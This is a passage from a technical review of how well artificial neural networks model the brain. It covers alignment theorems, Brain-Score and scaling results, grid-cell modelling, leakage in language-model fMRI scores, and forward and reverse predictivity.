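$$b + \sum_j v_j\, \varphi\big(g_j(x)\big) ,$$

where *gⱼ* is the sum computed by unit *j* in the layer before, φ is the nonlinearity and *vⱼ* is the unit's outgoing weights. If the last layers are aligned, A and B provide two such formulas for the same function, and every bend produced by one must appear in the other. Suppose also that each unit produces some bend that no other unit in its layer shares. The bends then pair the units off, which aligns the earlier layer, and the argument starts again from there. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering", after a pattern that researchers had already measured in networks trained from different random seeds.

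The proof also shows that the outgoing weights of matched units match, once the same affine map has translated between the networks. This is more useful for claims about mechanism than matched responses, because silencing a unit in A and its partner in B would then have equivalent effects on the next layer. That equivalence is the causal half of Craver and Kaplan's requirement, which no regression score can establish. If the theorem's conditions held for a brain and a network, behaviour on a hard task would be evidence about how the brain's parts depend on one another.

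The approximate version weakens with depth. Suppose the final layers differ by an error *e*, and suppose an error at one layer can be up to *L* times larger at the layer before it. Going back *k* layers, the share of units that match to a standard θ (where 1 is a perfect match) is at least

$$1 - \frac{e^2 L^{2k}}{(1-\theta)^2\, d} .$$

With *e* = 0.1, *L* = 2, θ = 0.9 and layers of 100 units, the guarantee is 96% one layer back, 36% three layers back and nothing four layers back. Nobody has measured *L* for a working network, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly the guarantee can disappear. Actual alignment may be much better than the bound.

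Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably "mathematically inevitable" for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. They leave open whether brains are minimal and whether learning avoids the rare networks for which the proof fails. The theorem also requires the two systems to agree closely at the end, which is harder to achieve than it sounds.

### Are trained networks and brains minimal?

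A network is "minimal" here if every unit is used and affects the output in a way that no other unit does, even if a smaller network could do the same task. Exact duplicate units do little harm, because the proof merges them into one.

Braun and colleagues' results show how much such conditions matter. Their networks are linear, so they lack the bends that the theorems above rely on, and solving the task barely constrains their hidden activity. But among solutions with the smallest possible weights, the task and data determine how similar the hidden activity is for any two inputs. Even then, the activity of individual units is arbitrary, because any rotation of the hidden layer works equally well.

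Noise in a network's weights can favour small weights even if no programmer imposes that preference. Braun and colleagues prove that robustness to noisy *weights* forces a network into representations that the task determines, but robustness to noisy *inputs* and good performance on new data do not. A network with two weights in sequence shows why. Its output *w*₂*w*₁*x* equals *x* when both weights are 1, and also when *w*₁ = 10 and *w*₂ = 0.1. Noise added to the input passes through both versions unchanged. Noise added to each weight produces an output error proportional to *w*₁² + *w*₂², which is 2 in the balanced version and about 100 in the other. Synapses in living brains fluctuate, which gives some reason to expect brains to avoid solutions with large, unbalanced weights. Testing a surrogate on new images can't show whether it has avoided them, because both kinds of solution can perform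 well.

Nonlinear networks have a different kind of freedom. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied a broad class of changes to a network's weights that leave its function unchanged. In the hidden layers, these changes amount to adding, duplicating or scaling features. The freedom grows as a network gets larger than its function requires, but some of it exists even in networks with no spare capacity. *Contravariance Theory* builds on this result by separating a core of features that the task needs from the additions. Its theorems cover the core, but in an oversized network the additions can make up most of what an experimenter measures.

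Yamins and Nayebi suspect that *m*/*d* is "often not tiny" in trained networks because larger language models keep getting better, which suggests that the extra units are useful. This evidence is indirect, since a larger model may use all its units on a task that a narrower one could have done nearly as well, in which case *m* stays low. They propose measuring the ratio by pruning units or retraining with narrower layers. For brains, they only speculate that evolution favoured minimal circuits because those use less energy.

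### When two networks share a task

Zippering begins with two networks whose final layers agree up to an affine map. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two systems can perform a hard task equally well without meeting this condition.

Nielsen and colleagues study models that assign a probability to each possible answer, including image classifiers and language models that predict the next word. Such a model turns the input into a list of numbers *f*(*x*), holds another list *g*(*y*) for each answer, and makes the answer's probability proportional to exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*)). If two models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their lists are varied enough to span the whole space, then their internal lists differ only by an invertible linear map, which is the condition zippering requires.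 But the researchers also construct pairs of models whose probabilities are arbitrarily close, by the usual measure, even though no linear map relates their internal lists.

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which weights each disagreement by how probable the answer is. Suppose one model gives a photograph of a cat the probabilities 0.999 for cat, 0.0009 for dog and 0.0001 for lorry, and a second model swaps the last two. The divergence is less than 0.002, although the first model treats a cat as more like a dog and the second as more like a lorry. Nielsen and colleagues' construction rearranges which answers are neighbours across the whole set, then increases the models' confidence until the disagreement almost disappears from the probabilities but remains in the internal lists.

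Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in practice. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and some pairs that performed about equally well had quite different representations. Ten categories is an easy task by current standards, so a defender of contravariance can reply that harder tasks would leave less room for such differences. But the proof applies whenever there are more possible answers than numbers in the internal list, which is true of many language models. To have similar representations, models in this family must not only match on the answers but also nearly agree on the relative odds of wrong answers, including very unlikely ones. Nielsen and colleagues define a measure of distance that captures this and prove that models close by that measure have similar representations.

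In their experiments on artificial data, wider networks were closer by this measure and had more similar representations, but the *m*/*d* bound gives a weaker guarantee as layers widen. The two results are compatible because the bound only limits how bad the match can be. Still, they suggest that training makes networks more similar in some way that the bound does not describe.

A monkey and a network are far from meeting the starting condition. Both can recognise objects, but nobody knows the full set of tasks that shaped the monkey's visual system, or which brain area should count as its last layer. An experimenter could gather some evidence by comparing the mistakes the two make, since mistakes provide information about the relative odds of different answers that accuracy alone does not.

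### Exceptional networks

The zippering theorem holds for "generic" parameters, meaning that the networks for which it fails form a set of measure zero. Weights drawn at random from a smooth distribution have zero probability of falling in that set.

In one exception, two small networks have the same inputs, the same number of units in each layer and the same output, but one unit in the second layer does something different in each. The example depends on an exact identity for softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, that holds only if one weight is exactly −1, two others are exactly 0 and the offsets match. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, which Yamins and Nayebi used while developing the proofs, took several hours to find it.

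However, training does not draw weights at random. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason why it should favour the exceptions, but they have not proved that it doesn't. The exact zeros in the example are a reason for some caution, because most pairs of neurons in a brain have no connection and therefore a weight of zero. One could treat the missing connections as part of the architecture and ask whether the theorem holds for generic values of the remaining weights, but that would need its own proof.

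Feedback raises a related difficulty. Yamins and Nayebi extend the argument to recurrent networks by treating each time step as another layer, so the comparison has to cover activity at every step. The relay and the loop show why, because in their settled state they perform the same trivial task, which doesn't require any unit to use a nonlinearity. *m* is therefore zero, and the bound guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi also cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which harder tasks made the activity of recurrent networks more similar across random seeds but made their weights less similar. They take this as support, since redundant units allow many sets of weights to carry out the same computation. The difference in weights is discouraging for anyone who hopes to infer wiring from a surrogate.

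### Transformers

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer passes a running list of numbers, the residual stream, through a series of blocks. In each block, attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, an ordinary layer of nonlinear units (the MLP) processes it, and both add their results to the stream.

Under conditions like those above, Yamins and Nayebi prove that the nonlinear units in the MLP match one to one, and that each attention head matches as a whole. The individual numbers in the residual stream need not match, because no nonlinearity acts on the stream itself. One can rotate the stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to compensate, and an idealised transformer's output will not change. The stream can still be weakly aligned from block to block, which is enough to extend the argument to earlier blocks.

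Even this needs an extra condition, because transformers rescale the stream before each step with an operation called LayerNorm, which discards any amount added equally to every number in the stream. Two blocks can therefore produce identical outputs from inputs that no affine map relates, though only for special weights. The proofs also assume ReLU or softplus units, but many transformers use a different function, GELU, for which the upstream argument is still missing.

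The result can be tested. In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues looked for one-to-one matches between vision transformers and found little sign of them. Yamins and Nayebi reply that the search covered the residual stream, the one place where the theory predicts no matches, and that matches should turn up among the MLP units and attention heads. Researchers who fit brain recordings to a transformer's residual stream should not expect its individual numbers to correspond to anything in particular.

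### Constraints from biology

Contravariance relies on task difficulty to single out particular units. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) also draw on biology, arguing that a few simple facts about brains remove much of the freedom that linear mappings ignore. Spikes and strong synapses use energy, which rules out arbitrary scaling. Firing rates can't be negative, which rules out most rotations. Long connections take up space, so each neuron's position matters and neurons are no longer interchangeable.

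Rotating a neural code can increase the energy it uses. Suppose two neurons must encode two independent quantities, *a* and *b*, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. If one neuron encodes *a* and the other *b*, each needs a baseline of 1, because firing rates can't be negative. The average squared firing rate, summed over both neurons, is then 8/3. The neurons could instead encode the mixtures (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2, which carry the same information, and a linear mapping would treat the two codes as equivalent. But the mixtures can be as low as −√2, so each baseline must rise to √2, and the total becomes 14/3, which is 75% more. A brain that saves energy should therefore give each quantity its own neuron.

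How much less efficient the mixed code is depends on how *a* and *b* vary together in the world. The mixed code needs its high baseline because *a* and *b* sometimes reach their extremes at the same time. If they never did, and their values filled a disc instead of a square, the two codes would be equally efficient. Whittington and Dorrell cite work that uses this dependence to explain when grid cells, which fire when an animal is at regularly spaced locations, shift their firing towards rewards.

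So far, the constraints determine only how a brain represents an answer it could have reached in many ways. Whittington and Dorrell make the bolder claim that the constraints also affect which algorithm the brain uses. Their example, taken from Jarvis and colleagues, has four points at the corners of a square, with opposite corners in the same class. No straight line in the square's plane separates the classes, but a third coordinate separates them by a gap Δ. When Δ is large, a trained network uses two hidden units that read the third coordinate directly. When Δ is small, reading it would take large weights, which the constraints penalize, so the network uses one hidden unit for each corner instead. Examining the hidden units individually would show which method the network was using.

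Jarvis and colleagues had explained the switch by proposing that training settles on whichever solution it finds faster. Whittington and Dorrell show that the penalties on energy use predict the same switch. The two explanations would make different predictions for a brain that learned quickly but had energy to spare. Which explanation is right does not matter for inferring an algorithm from the recordings.

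Research on the sense of direction supports the approach. Networks trained to track their position from their own movements learn a ring-like circuit that anatomists have also found in the fly brain. Grid cells are a different kind of example, because their population activity, when reduced to a few dimensions, looks much like that of place cells, which typically fire at a single location. Recordings from individual neurons clearly distinguish the two types, and led theorists to propose different circuits and functions for them. Whittington and Dorrell concede that other analyses would also have told the two types apart.

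If these results are right, neuroscientists who judge surrogates by linear mappings are discarding some of their best evidence about mechanism. They could instead build the constraints into the network and compare its units with neurons one by one. Electrodes and calcium imaging allow this comparison, but fMRI does not.

Whittington and Dorrell describe their thesis as "a long way from substantiated". Their best cases come from navigation and from memory for sequences, where theorists can write down both the task and some candidate algorithms. This is harder to do for vision, the area most surrogates model. Without candidate algorithms, a researcher can find that a unit and a neuron respond alike and still not know which algorithm the match supports.

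## Scoring many models against recordings

If a hard task has few solutions, networks that do the task better should also predict the brain better. Neuroscientists were testing this idea years before Yamins and Nayebi had theorems about it. They gathered or built many networks, scored each one on a task and on how well it predicted neural recordings, and checked whether the two scores rose together.

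### Better recognisers made better predictors

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, recorded from 168 sites in IT while monkeys looked at 5,760 images. Each image showed a computer-rendered object from one of eight categories, such as chairs or faces, at a varying position, size and angle on an unrelated background. They then ran nearly 6,000 small convolutional networks on the same images. For each network, they measured how well a simple classifier could read the object's category from the output, and how well a weighted sum of the outputs predicted each IT site's responses.

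The networks had one to three layers, with random filter weights and 57 adjustable settings. The researchers picked about a third of the networks at random, found another third by searching for good recognisers, and found the rest by searching for a good fit to IT. The correlation between recognition performance and IT fit was 0.55 among the random networks and 0.78 among those from the search for good recognisers. No single setting correlated with IT fit nearly as well as recognition performance did. The best recognisers predicted IT as well as the networks selected for IT fit, although the search for recognisers never used neural data.

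Yamins and colleagues then built a larger, four-layer network by searching for good performance on a separate set of objects. It explained 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. They took these results to suggest that selection for performance had directly shaped the brain's mechanisms. But the evidence is correlational and comes from a single family of networks. A correlation of 0.55 leaves about 70% of the variation in how well the networks fit IT unexplained (1 − 0.55²), so many random networks recognised objects fairly well without resembling IT much. The researchers also held that neither performance nor a layered architecture is enough without the other.

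### The leaderboard

Brain-Score turned this kind of comparison into a public ranking. In the 2019 version that Kubilius and colleagues describe, a network's score is the average of four parts: its fit to V4, its fit to IT, how closely its mistakes resemble people's, and whether it takes longer on the images that IT takes longer to resolve. Feedforward networks get zero for timing because they produce their answer in one pass. CORnet-S, which is recurrent, scored 0.25 for timing, which added about 0.06 to its total of 0.471, the highest in the ranking. It was still one of the top models when the researchers left timing out.

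Among networks that classified less than 70% of ImageNet pictures correctly, accuracy and Brain-Score had a correlation of 0.90. Above 70% there was no significant correlation. PNASNet, one of the most accurate networks of its day at 82.9%, came thirteenth on Brain-Score. Kubilius and colleagues suggest that training tricks may be partly responsible, since some of them barely affect ImageNet accuracy but make a network's features less useful for other tasks, which may include predicting neural responses.

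When researchers try to maximize a score, the result also depends on how extensively they searched. The CORnet-S team tried hundreds of architectures and stopped training when Brain-Score peaked, even though ImageNet accuracy was still rising. To check whether the ranking depended on the data used, they rescored the other networks on new recordings. With new monkeys and the old images, the old and new scores correlated at 0.87. With very different images, the correlation fell to 0.57, so one set of scores accounted for only about a third of the variation in the other. Because they left CORnet-S out of this check, it can't show how much of that model's lead came from the search.

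### A decline, then a plateau

By 2023 the trend had reversed among the most accurate networks. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) examined 104 networks on the Brain-Score website. In all three IT datasets it examined there, networks got worse at predicting IT as they got more accurate on ImageNet.

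They found the same decline in 135 networks using recordings that show which parts of a picture drive a neuron. The experimenters had mapped the neural response across each picture by showing it many times in different positions. The IT neurons responded to faces, to other objects and to things that usually accompany faces. In the most accurate networks, the units that fitted these neurons best often responded strongly to the background.

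Linsley and colleagues proposed a remedy called the neural harmonizer, which adds a term to the training objective that penalises a network for relying on different parts of a picture from those that people find important. Six networks trained this way predicted IT better than the best of the 135. Because the six had standard architectures, the researchers attribute the decline more to training routines and data than to architecture. That is plausible, but the reported test compared the six with other published networks, not with copies trained in the same way without the extra term. The recordings also covered only 95 neurons in two monkeys, all in patches of IT that respond to faces, with 14 pictures per monkey.

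Published networks differ in size, data and training method all at once, so a decline across them can't show that accuracy itself is to blame. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, avoided much of this problem by training more than 600 networks themselves. They varied the architecture, the number of parameters and the number of training images, from one per category up to the full dataset, and scored every network on V1, V2, V4, IT and behaviour. Two curves summarise the results:

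$$S_{\text{neural}} = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}, \qquad S_{\text{behaviour}} = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06},$$

where *C* is the computing used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations, and 1 is the highest possible score. Neural fit levels off at 0.48, while agreement with primate behaviour keeps rising. (The 0.48 covers several areas and isn't comparable with the 48.5% of 2014, which is a share of variance in IT alone.)

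The behavioural curve approaches a perfect score of 1, but halving the remaining distance takes about a 100,000-fold increase in computing. For neural fit, halving the distance to 0.48 takes about a 76-fold increase. The perfect behavioural score is an extrapolation far beyond any model the researchers trained, and they warn that the curves may not hold there.

The plateau remained under most of the changes Gokce and Schrimpf tried. Scores also levelled off for networks trained without labels, and adversarial training moved networks along the same curve. Extra images helped more than extra parameters, provided the images were varied; training on handwritten digits hardly helped. Scale mattered most for behaviour, then for IT, and least for V1.

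It may be safer to read both studies as showing a plateau rather than a decline, since networks trained under controlled conditions did not get worse at predicting neural responses. Even so, larger networks make more primate-like choices without better predicting the neurons thought to support those choices. Either the networks reach these choices somewhat differently from primates, or the linear mapping misses a real resemblance.

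### Very different networks score nearly alike

The networks' scores also converge as they plateau. In Gokce and Schrimpf's data, recurrent and convolutional networks had a clear lead over transformers when training images were scarce, but lost most of it when images were plentiful.

Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024, *Nature Communications*) found near-ties on a larger scale when they compared how well 224 networks predicted fMRI responses in higher visual cortex. Where possible, they compared groups of networks that differed in only one respect, such as architecture. Accuracy differed little between convolutional networks and transformers, or between networks trained on images alone and those trained on images with captions. The training images made the largest difference. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, an earlier comparison, also found that all the architectures it tested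 predicted human visual areas equally well after training and fitting.

Networks with similar scores still had clearly different representations, so Conwell and colleagues suspected that the standard methods might be too flexible. A supporter of contravariance could instead take these ties as signs that different networks converge on one solution. But the architectures also differ in mechanism. A transformer can combine information from opposite corners of a picture in a single step, while a convolutional network has to pass it along through many small neighbourhoods. The brain can't match both in this respect, so a score that ties them doesn't show how the brain does it. Han, Poggio and Cheung later tested this concern directly, using systems whose mechanism they knew.

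Networks may tie partly because they have a few dimensions of activity in common. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) looked for dimensions that recur across networks with different designs, tasks and training data. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity to human fMRI responses. The usual comparison may therefore depend mostly on what nearly every vision network learns, and hardly at all on how one network's mechanism differs from another's.

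### Untrained networks as a baseline

An untrained network has the same architecture as a trained one but random weights, so if its features predict neural responses, learning can't be the reason. Gokce and Schrimpf found that fully convolutional networks had high neural alignment before training, while transformers and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, started lower.

Even with random weights, a convolutional network applies small filters across the whole picture, discards part of each result through a nonlinearity, and pools the rest over larger and larger regions, producing thousands of different measurements of local texture and contrast. Visual neurons also respond to local patterns, and a regression can combine the measurements in whatever mixture best fits each neuron.

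Researchers therefore need to compare a trained network's score with that of an untrained network with the same architecture. If the untrained network scores 0.30 and the trained one 0.45, training accounts for 0.15. The other 0.30 reflects the architecture, the images and the flexibility of the regression. Part of that 0.30 may be evidence about the brain, since local filters and pooling roughly describe early vision, but it isn't evidence that the brain and the network have learned the same thing.

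### Dimensionality

Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, looked for a simpler property that could predict a network's score. They measured effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of independent directions over which a layer's activity spreads. If λ*ᵢ* is the variance of the activity along its *i*-th principal component, then

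$$ED = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} .$$

Three units that always rise and fall together have an effective dimensionality of 1. Three independent units have an effective dimensionality of 3 if their variances are equal, and (4 + 1 + 1)²/(4² + 1² + 1²) = 36/18 = 2 if their variances are 4, 1 and 1.

Among 568 layers, mostly from the ResNet family of convolutional networks, those with higher effective dimensionality predicted monkey IT better. The relationship held separately for untrained networks, networks trained with labels and networks trained without them. It also held when the researchers compared the same layer across networks, so neither depth nor the number of units can account for it. They saw a similar pattern in human fMRI, and a weaker one in most other visual areas, but not in monkey V1.

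A layer with many dimensions can score well by luck. Suppose a brain area uses 10 of 1,000 equally likely visual features. On average, a network with a random 50 of them will contain 5% of the features the area uses, and a network with a random 500 will contain half. With enough stimuli, the regression can give the irrelevant features weights near zero, so they barely lower the network's score. Elmoznino and Bonner reached the same conclusion from more careful simulations, and point out that high-dimensional networks should usually predict better even if the brain's code is low-dimensional.

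Dimensionality seems to be a good guide to brain fit among similar convolutional networks but a poor one across families of networks. Conwell and colleagues found no correlation between the two across their varied set of trained networks. Elmoznino and Bonner reply that different architectures rescale their activity in different ways, so their dimensionality values aren't comparable, and that Conwell and colleagues' measure mixed the variety of features with their layout in space. In Canatar and colleagues' analysis, which patterns a network expresses mattered more than how many.

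High dimensionality can also be useful. Layers with more dimensions were better at learning 50 new categories from 50 pictures each. Animals also need to learn new categories, so a rich set of features may be part of what makes both brains and networks good at vision. The two would then use a similar kind of code, but we still wouldn't know what circuit computes it.

Chen and Bonner's result, that fewer than ten dimensions are enough, seems to contradict Elmoznino and Bonner's. The choice of measure can't fully explain the difference, because Elmoznino and Bonner also saw their effect with a similarity measure that involves no fitting. But Chen and Bonner discarded dimensions within each network, while Elmoznino and Bonner compared layers from many networks. Both results could hold if layers with more dimensions are also more likely to contain the shared core.

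### Matching layers to areas

Cao and Yamins's case for trained networks rested partly on early layers best predicting early visual areas and late layers best predicting later ones. This order depends partly on what a network has learned. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, most trained networks predicted V4 best from a higher layer than V1, but an untrained network and networks trained on a few simpler tasks, such as finding edges, predicted both areas best from the same layer.

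But a network can predict responses in these areas well without representing them in that order. St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, trained networks directly on fMRI responses from V1 to V4. One network used a single chain of layers for all four areas, and another gave each area its own branch. The branching network predicted brain activity accurately without arranging the areas in a hierarchy. A single chain of layers may produce a hierarchy partly because its structure leaves no other place for the later areas.

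Aw, Kotar, Yamins and colleagues (2026) make a claim of this kind in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*. They trained a network on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by young children. The network learned to predict a video frame from an earlier frame and a tenth of the frame itself. For each visual area, they then found the first layer whose predictions reached the noise ceiling. Predictions for early areas reached it in earlier layers, and sooner in training, than predictions for later areas. Aw and colleagues read this as support for an explicit "mechanistic mapping" between layers and areas.

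The network's training data makes this result more interesting than another good score from a network trained on ImageNet. Switching from its usual training videos to the children's lowered its peak fit in higher visual areas by about 2%, against about 10% for a rival video model. That answers an old objection, that no animal learns to see from a million labelled photographs. The mapping has the same weakness as earlier ones, because St-Yves and colleagues' branching network had no such order and still predicted well. Scores near the ceiling are also a problem, because a dataset can't distinguish between networks that have all reached its ceiling. Gokce and Schrimpf's plateau was at about half the maximum, but on different recordings, so the estimate of how much of the brain's response networks still miss in 2026 depends heavily on the benchmark.

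### Grid cells and the choices of modellers

Modellers who report a successful comparison seldom say how many other networks they could have built. This became the central issue in a dispute about grid cells, the neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced locations. In 2018 two teams reported that networks trained in path integration (tracking one's position from one's own movements) developed units resembling grid cells. In 2021 Nayebi and colleagues scored such networks against recordings from the same part of the brain, and the best came close to the noise ceiling. These results suggested, but did not establish, that brains have grid cells because they do path integration.

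Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete disputed this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks with different settings. Many learned path integration, but few developed grid-like units. The outcome depended on the training target, which is usually the activity of simulated place cells rather than the network's coordinates. Grid-like units appeared when each simulated cell had a ring of inhibition around its favoured location and a width in a suitable range. They mostly did not appear when the target was a pair of coordinates or a plain bump of activity, or when the simulated cells varied in width and number of favoured locations, as real place cells do. The width the modellers chose also set the spacing of the grid.

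Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or do not appear in trained path integrators* (2022) that none of this was arbitrary, because their earlier theory had already specified when grid cells should appear. A place cell with an inhibitory ring favours patterns that repeat at one spacing. If activity can't go below zero, the best such pattern combines three sets of waves at 60 degrees to one another, which produces the hexagonal layout of grid cells. A plain bump favours no particular spacing, so the theory predicts no grid, which matches the results from the 11,000 networks.

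The two sides largely agree about when grids appear. The reply rebuts the charge of fragility, because the conditions that produce grids are known. But it doesn't show that path integration alone explains grid cells, since networks can do path integration without them. The explanation also depends on whether something in the brain plays the part of that particular target, which only evidence about real place cells and their connections can establish. This dependence became clear because thousands of networks did the task without developing grids, and a high score for the winning network could not have revealed it.

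### What language models' scores consist of

Language models have produced some of the highest scores. In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the best models predicted nearly all the explainable variance in one set of fMRI responses to sentences. Untrained language models also did surprisingly well, which some took as a sign that the transformer architecture is brain-like.

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three of the datasets from that work. It first examined how earlier studies had split the data into a fitting set and a test set. In one dataset, people read short passages, and the earlier studies assigned individual sentences to the two sets at random, so a test sentence's neighbours were usually in the fitting set. Brain signals drift slowly, which makes responses to neighbouring sentences alike whatever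 the sentences mean. If neighbouring responses have a correlation of 0.8, a model that knows nothing about language and copies the response to the previous sentence will also score 0.8.

To measure the leak, the researchers built a predictor that encoded only which sentences were close together in time. With random splits into training and test sets, it outscored the language models and accounted for most of the variance those models explained. Keeping each passage entirely within one set removes most of this advantage.

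With the data split properly, Feghhi and colleagues tested what else might explain the scores. On the passage-reading data, untrained language models explained nothing beyond what sentence length and position in the passage already explained. This removes the evidence for a brain-like architecture, at least in this dataset. For trained models, the same two features plus a fixed list of word meanings accounted for most of the score, once the researchers had replaced pronouns with the nouns they stood for. Sentence structure and the sense of a word in context added a small amount. Hadidi and colleagues similarly found that simple features such as position and word rate (words per unit of time) could account for most of the variance explained by GPT2-XL, a 2019 language model.

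Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance of audio models*, carried out a similar analysis for networks that process speech. Nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on the brain had listened to half an hour of a podcast. The analysts predicted the activity at 1,268 electrodes in three ways: from a speech network, from a set of features that people can interpret, and from both together. If *A* is the network and *B* the set of features, the variance they share is

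$$R^2_{\text{shared}} = R^2_A + R^2_B - R^2_{A,B} .$$

For example, if the network explains 10% of the variance, the features 9% and both together 11%, then they share 8%, which is four fifths of what the network explains. In the real data, the shared portion was over 95% for the networks' earliest layers and over 75% for the last. The analysts kept each stretch of time together when splitting the data, so the random-split leak does not affect these figures.

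This result differs from the one for word rate, however, because the interpretable features in Shimizu and colleagues' study include things a speech area presumably should represent, such as sound frequencies, phonemes, grammar, and the answers to 56 yes-or-no questions about what each word means. If a network predicts the brain because both carry information about phonemes, the match is real, and the analysis has made it easier to understand. But a network can also predict the brain because both respond whenever there are more words, and that match reveals almost nothing about language. The percentage of the score that is "explained" can be the same in either case, so the list of features matters as much as the percentage.

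Shimizu and colleagues found that the part simple features don't explain also grows with the size of the network and is largest in areas associated with higher-level processing. Nobody has yet identified what it contains. The older results with GPT2-XL, which is tiny by current standards, shouldn't be applied to today's models without a new test.

### An audit that no model passed

The most sweeping negative result comes from *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026), which requires a model to pass every one of several tests. The model's features must predict held-out brain responses better than both nuisance variables and the strongest of several deliberately spoiled alternatives, such as the same features shifted in time or random features with the same number of dimensions. The model's pattern of fits across brain sites must resemble the pattern found between brains. Removing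 one kind of linguistic information must selectively harm the predictions that depend on it. The scores must also be reasonably high compared with the agreement between brain recordings.

None of the 146 comparisons that reached the final stage passed. Jia classifies all of them as explained by the controls and concludes that prediction scores are not enough to establish alignment. To show that the audit could detect a real effect, Jia ran it on artificial data with a planted signal, which passed every test. In one dataset, brain recordings from one run also matched the pattern of another run.

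The problem starts earlier, in the prediction stage, where only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive raw score. In the other 379, the model's predictions had no positive correlation with the brain responses, so there was no apparent success for a control to explain away. Jia also counts 196 comparisons that beat the nuisance variables, but at least 161 of these had no positive score and beat the nuisance variables only because those did even worse. This also weakens the later tests, since removing linguistic information can show little when the full model predicts nothing.

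The sample is narrow too. Of the 146 final comparisons, 134 came from a single dataset of magnetoencephalography recordings, and the largest of the six language models had only 1.7 billion parameters. Jia acknowledges the limited range of models and the uneven coverage of datasets. One of the smaller datasets was the podcast recording that Shimizu and colleagues also used. Their predictions reached correlations of about 0.7 at the best electrodes, though they used speech networks, so the comparison is loose. Those recordings clearly contain a signal that a network can predict, and Jia's models mostly failed to predict it. The audit is a useful list of the tests a strong claim of alignment would need to pass, but it shows little about encoding models that fit the brain well, because it examined hardly any.

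## Stricter ways of comparing a model with a brain

One-way regression, which predicts neural responses from a network's units, barely penalises the network for units that have no counterpart in the brain. The simplest fix is to also predict the network's units from the neural responses.

### Predicting the model from the brain

Suppose a brain area encodes two independent quantities, *a* and *b*, and a network has four units that encode *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The network predicts every neuron perfectly. The neurons predict the units for *a* and *b* but not those for *c* and *d*, so the network's average reverse score is 50%.

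Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, found this kind of asymmetry in macaque IT. Networks that explained about 50% of the variance in the neurons often contained units that the neurons could not predict, but neurons from different monkeys predicted each other about equally well. Their conference abstract from the same year, *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, describes recordings from 288 sites in two monkeys that viewed 1,320 images of objects.

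*Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026) gives the clearest figure for the average size of the gap. It compares 168 IT sites with a network trained on unlabelled photographs, a type of network with an especially large asymmetry. The neurons explained only 12% of the variance in the network's units.

A few hundred sites are a tiny sample of IT, so a network unit that they fail to predict might still encode something that unrecorded neurons encode. The comparison between monkeys makes this less likely, because samples of similar size predicted each other about equally well. It is still possible, since electrodes in both monkeys may pick up the same common signals while the network unit matches a rare one.

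The units that neurons predict best also seem to matter more for behaviour. Muzellec and Kar compared the best-predicted tenth of units with the worst-predicted tenth in four networks, including a transformer. The best-predicted units more accurately reflected which images people and monkeys found hard. In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, Mineault (2026) suggests that networks are less constrained than brains and pick up many brittle features that don't generalise. In support, he notes that adversarially trained networks have higher reverse scores.

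Mineault also explains how the asymmetry fits with Chen and Bonner's finding that fewer than ten shared dimensions account for most of a network's similarity to the brain. Their comparison gives most weight to high-variance dimensions. A network can share those with the brain and still have many low-variance dimensions of its own.

In a talk, *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, Muzellec reported that larger capacity and better performance on a single task raised models' forward scores but lowered their reverse scores, while training on several behaviourally meaningful objectives could improve both.

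Kostousov and colleagues changed the balance deliberately. They added a training penalty that controlled how quickly variance falls from a layer's largest component to its smaller ones. A steeper fall concentrates the activity in fewer dimensions. With the steepest falls they tested, the neurons explained 29% of the variance in the units, up from 12%. The researchers combined the forward score *F* and the reverse score *R* as

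$$\frac{2FR}{F+R},$$

which is low if either score is low. This combined score rose from about 20% to 31%. They call the loss in forward prediction modest, but their formula and figures imply, roughly, that *F* fell from somewhere above 40% to about 33%.

Some of the gain may come from having fewer dimensions. If the four-unit network loses *c* and *d*, its reverse score rises from 50% to 100%, although its versions of *a* and *b* are no more brain-like. Reverse prediction therefore favours networks that omit features, much as forward prediction favours networks with many. Using both directions guards against both biases but can't identify a circuit. A network and a copy with its hidden layer rotated predict each other perfectly, and so do the relay and the loop in their settled state.

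### What the other measures ignore

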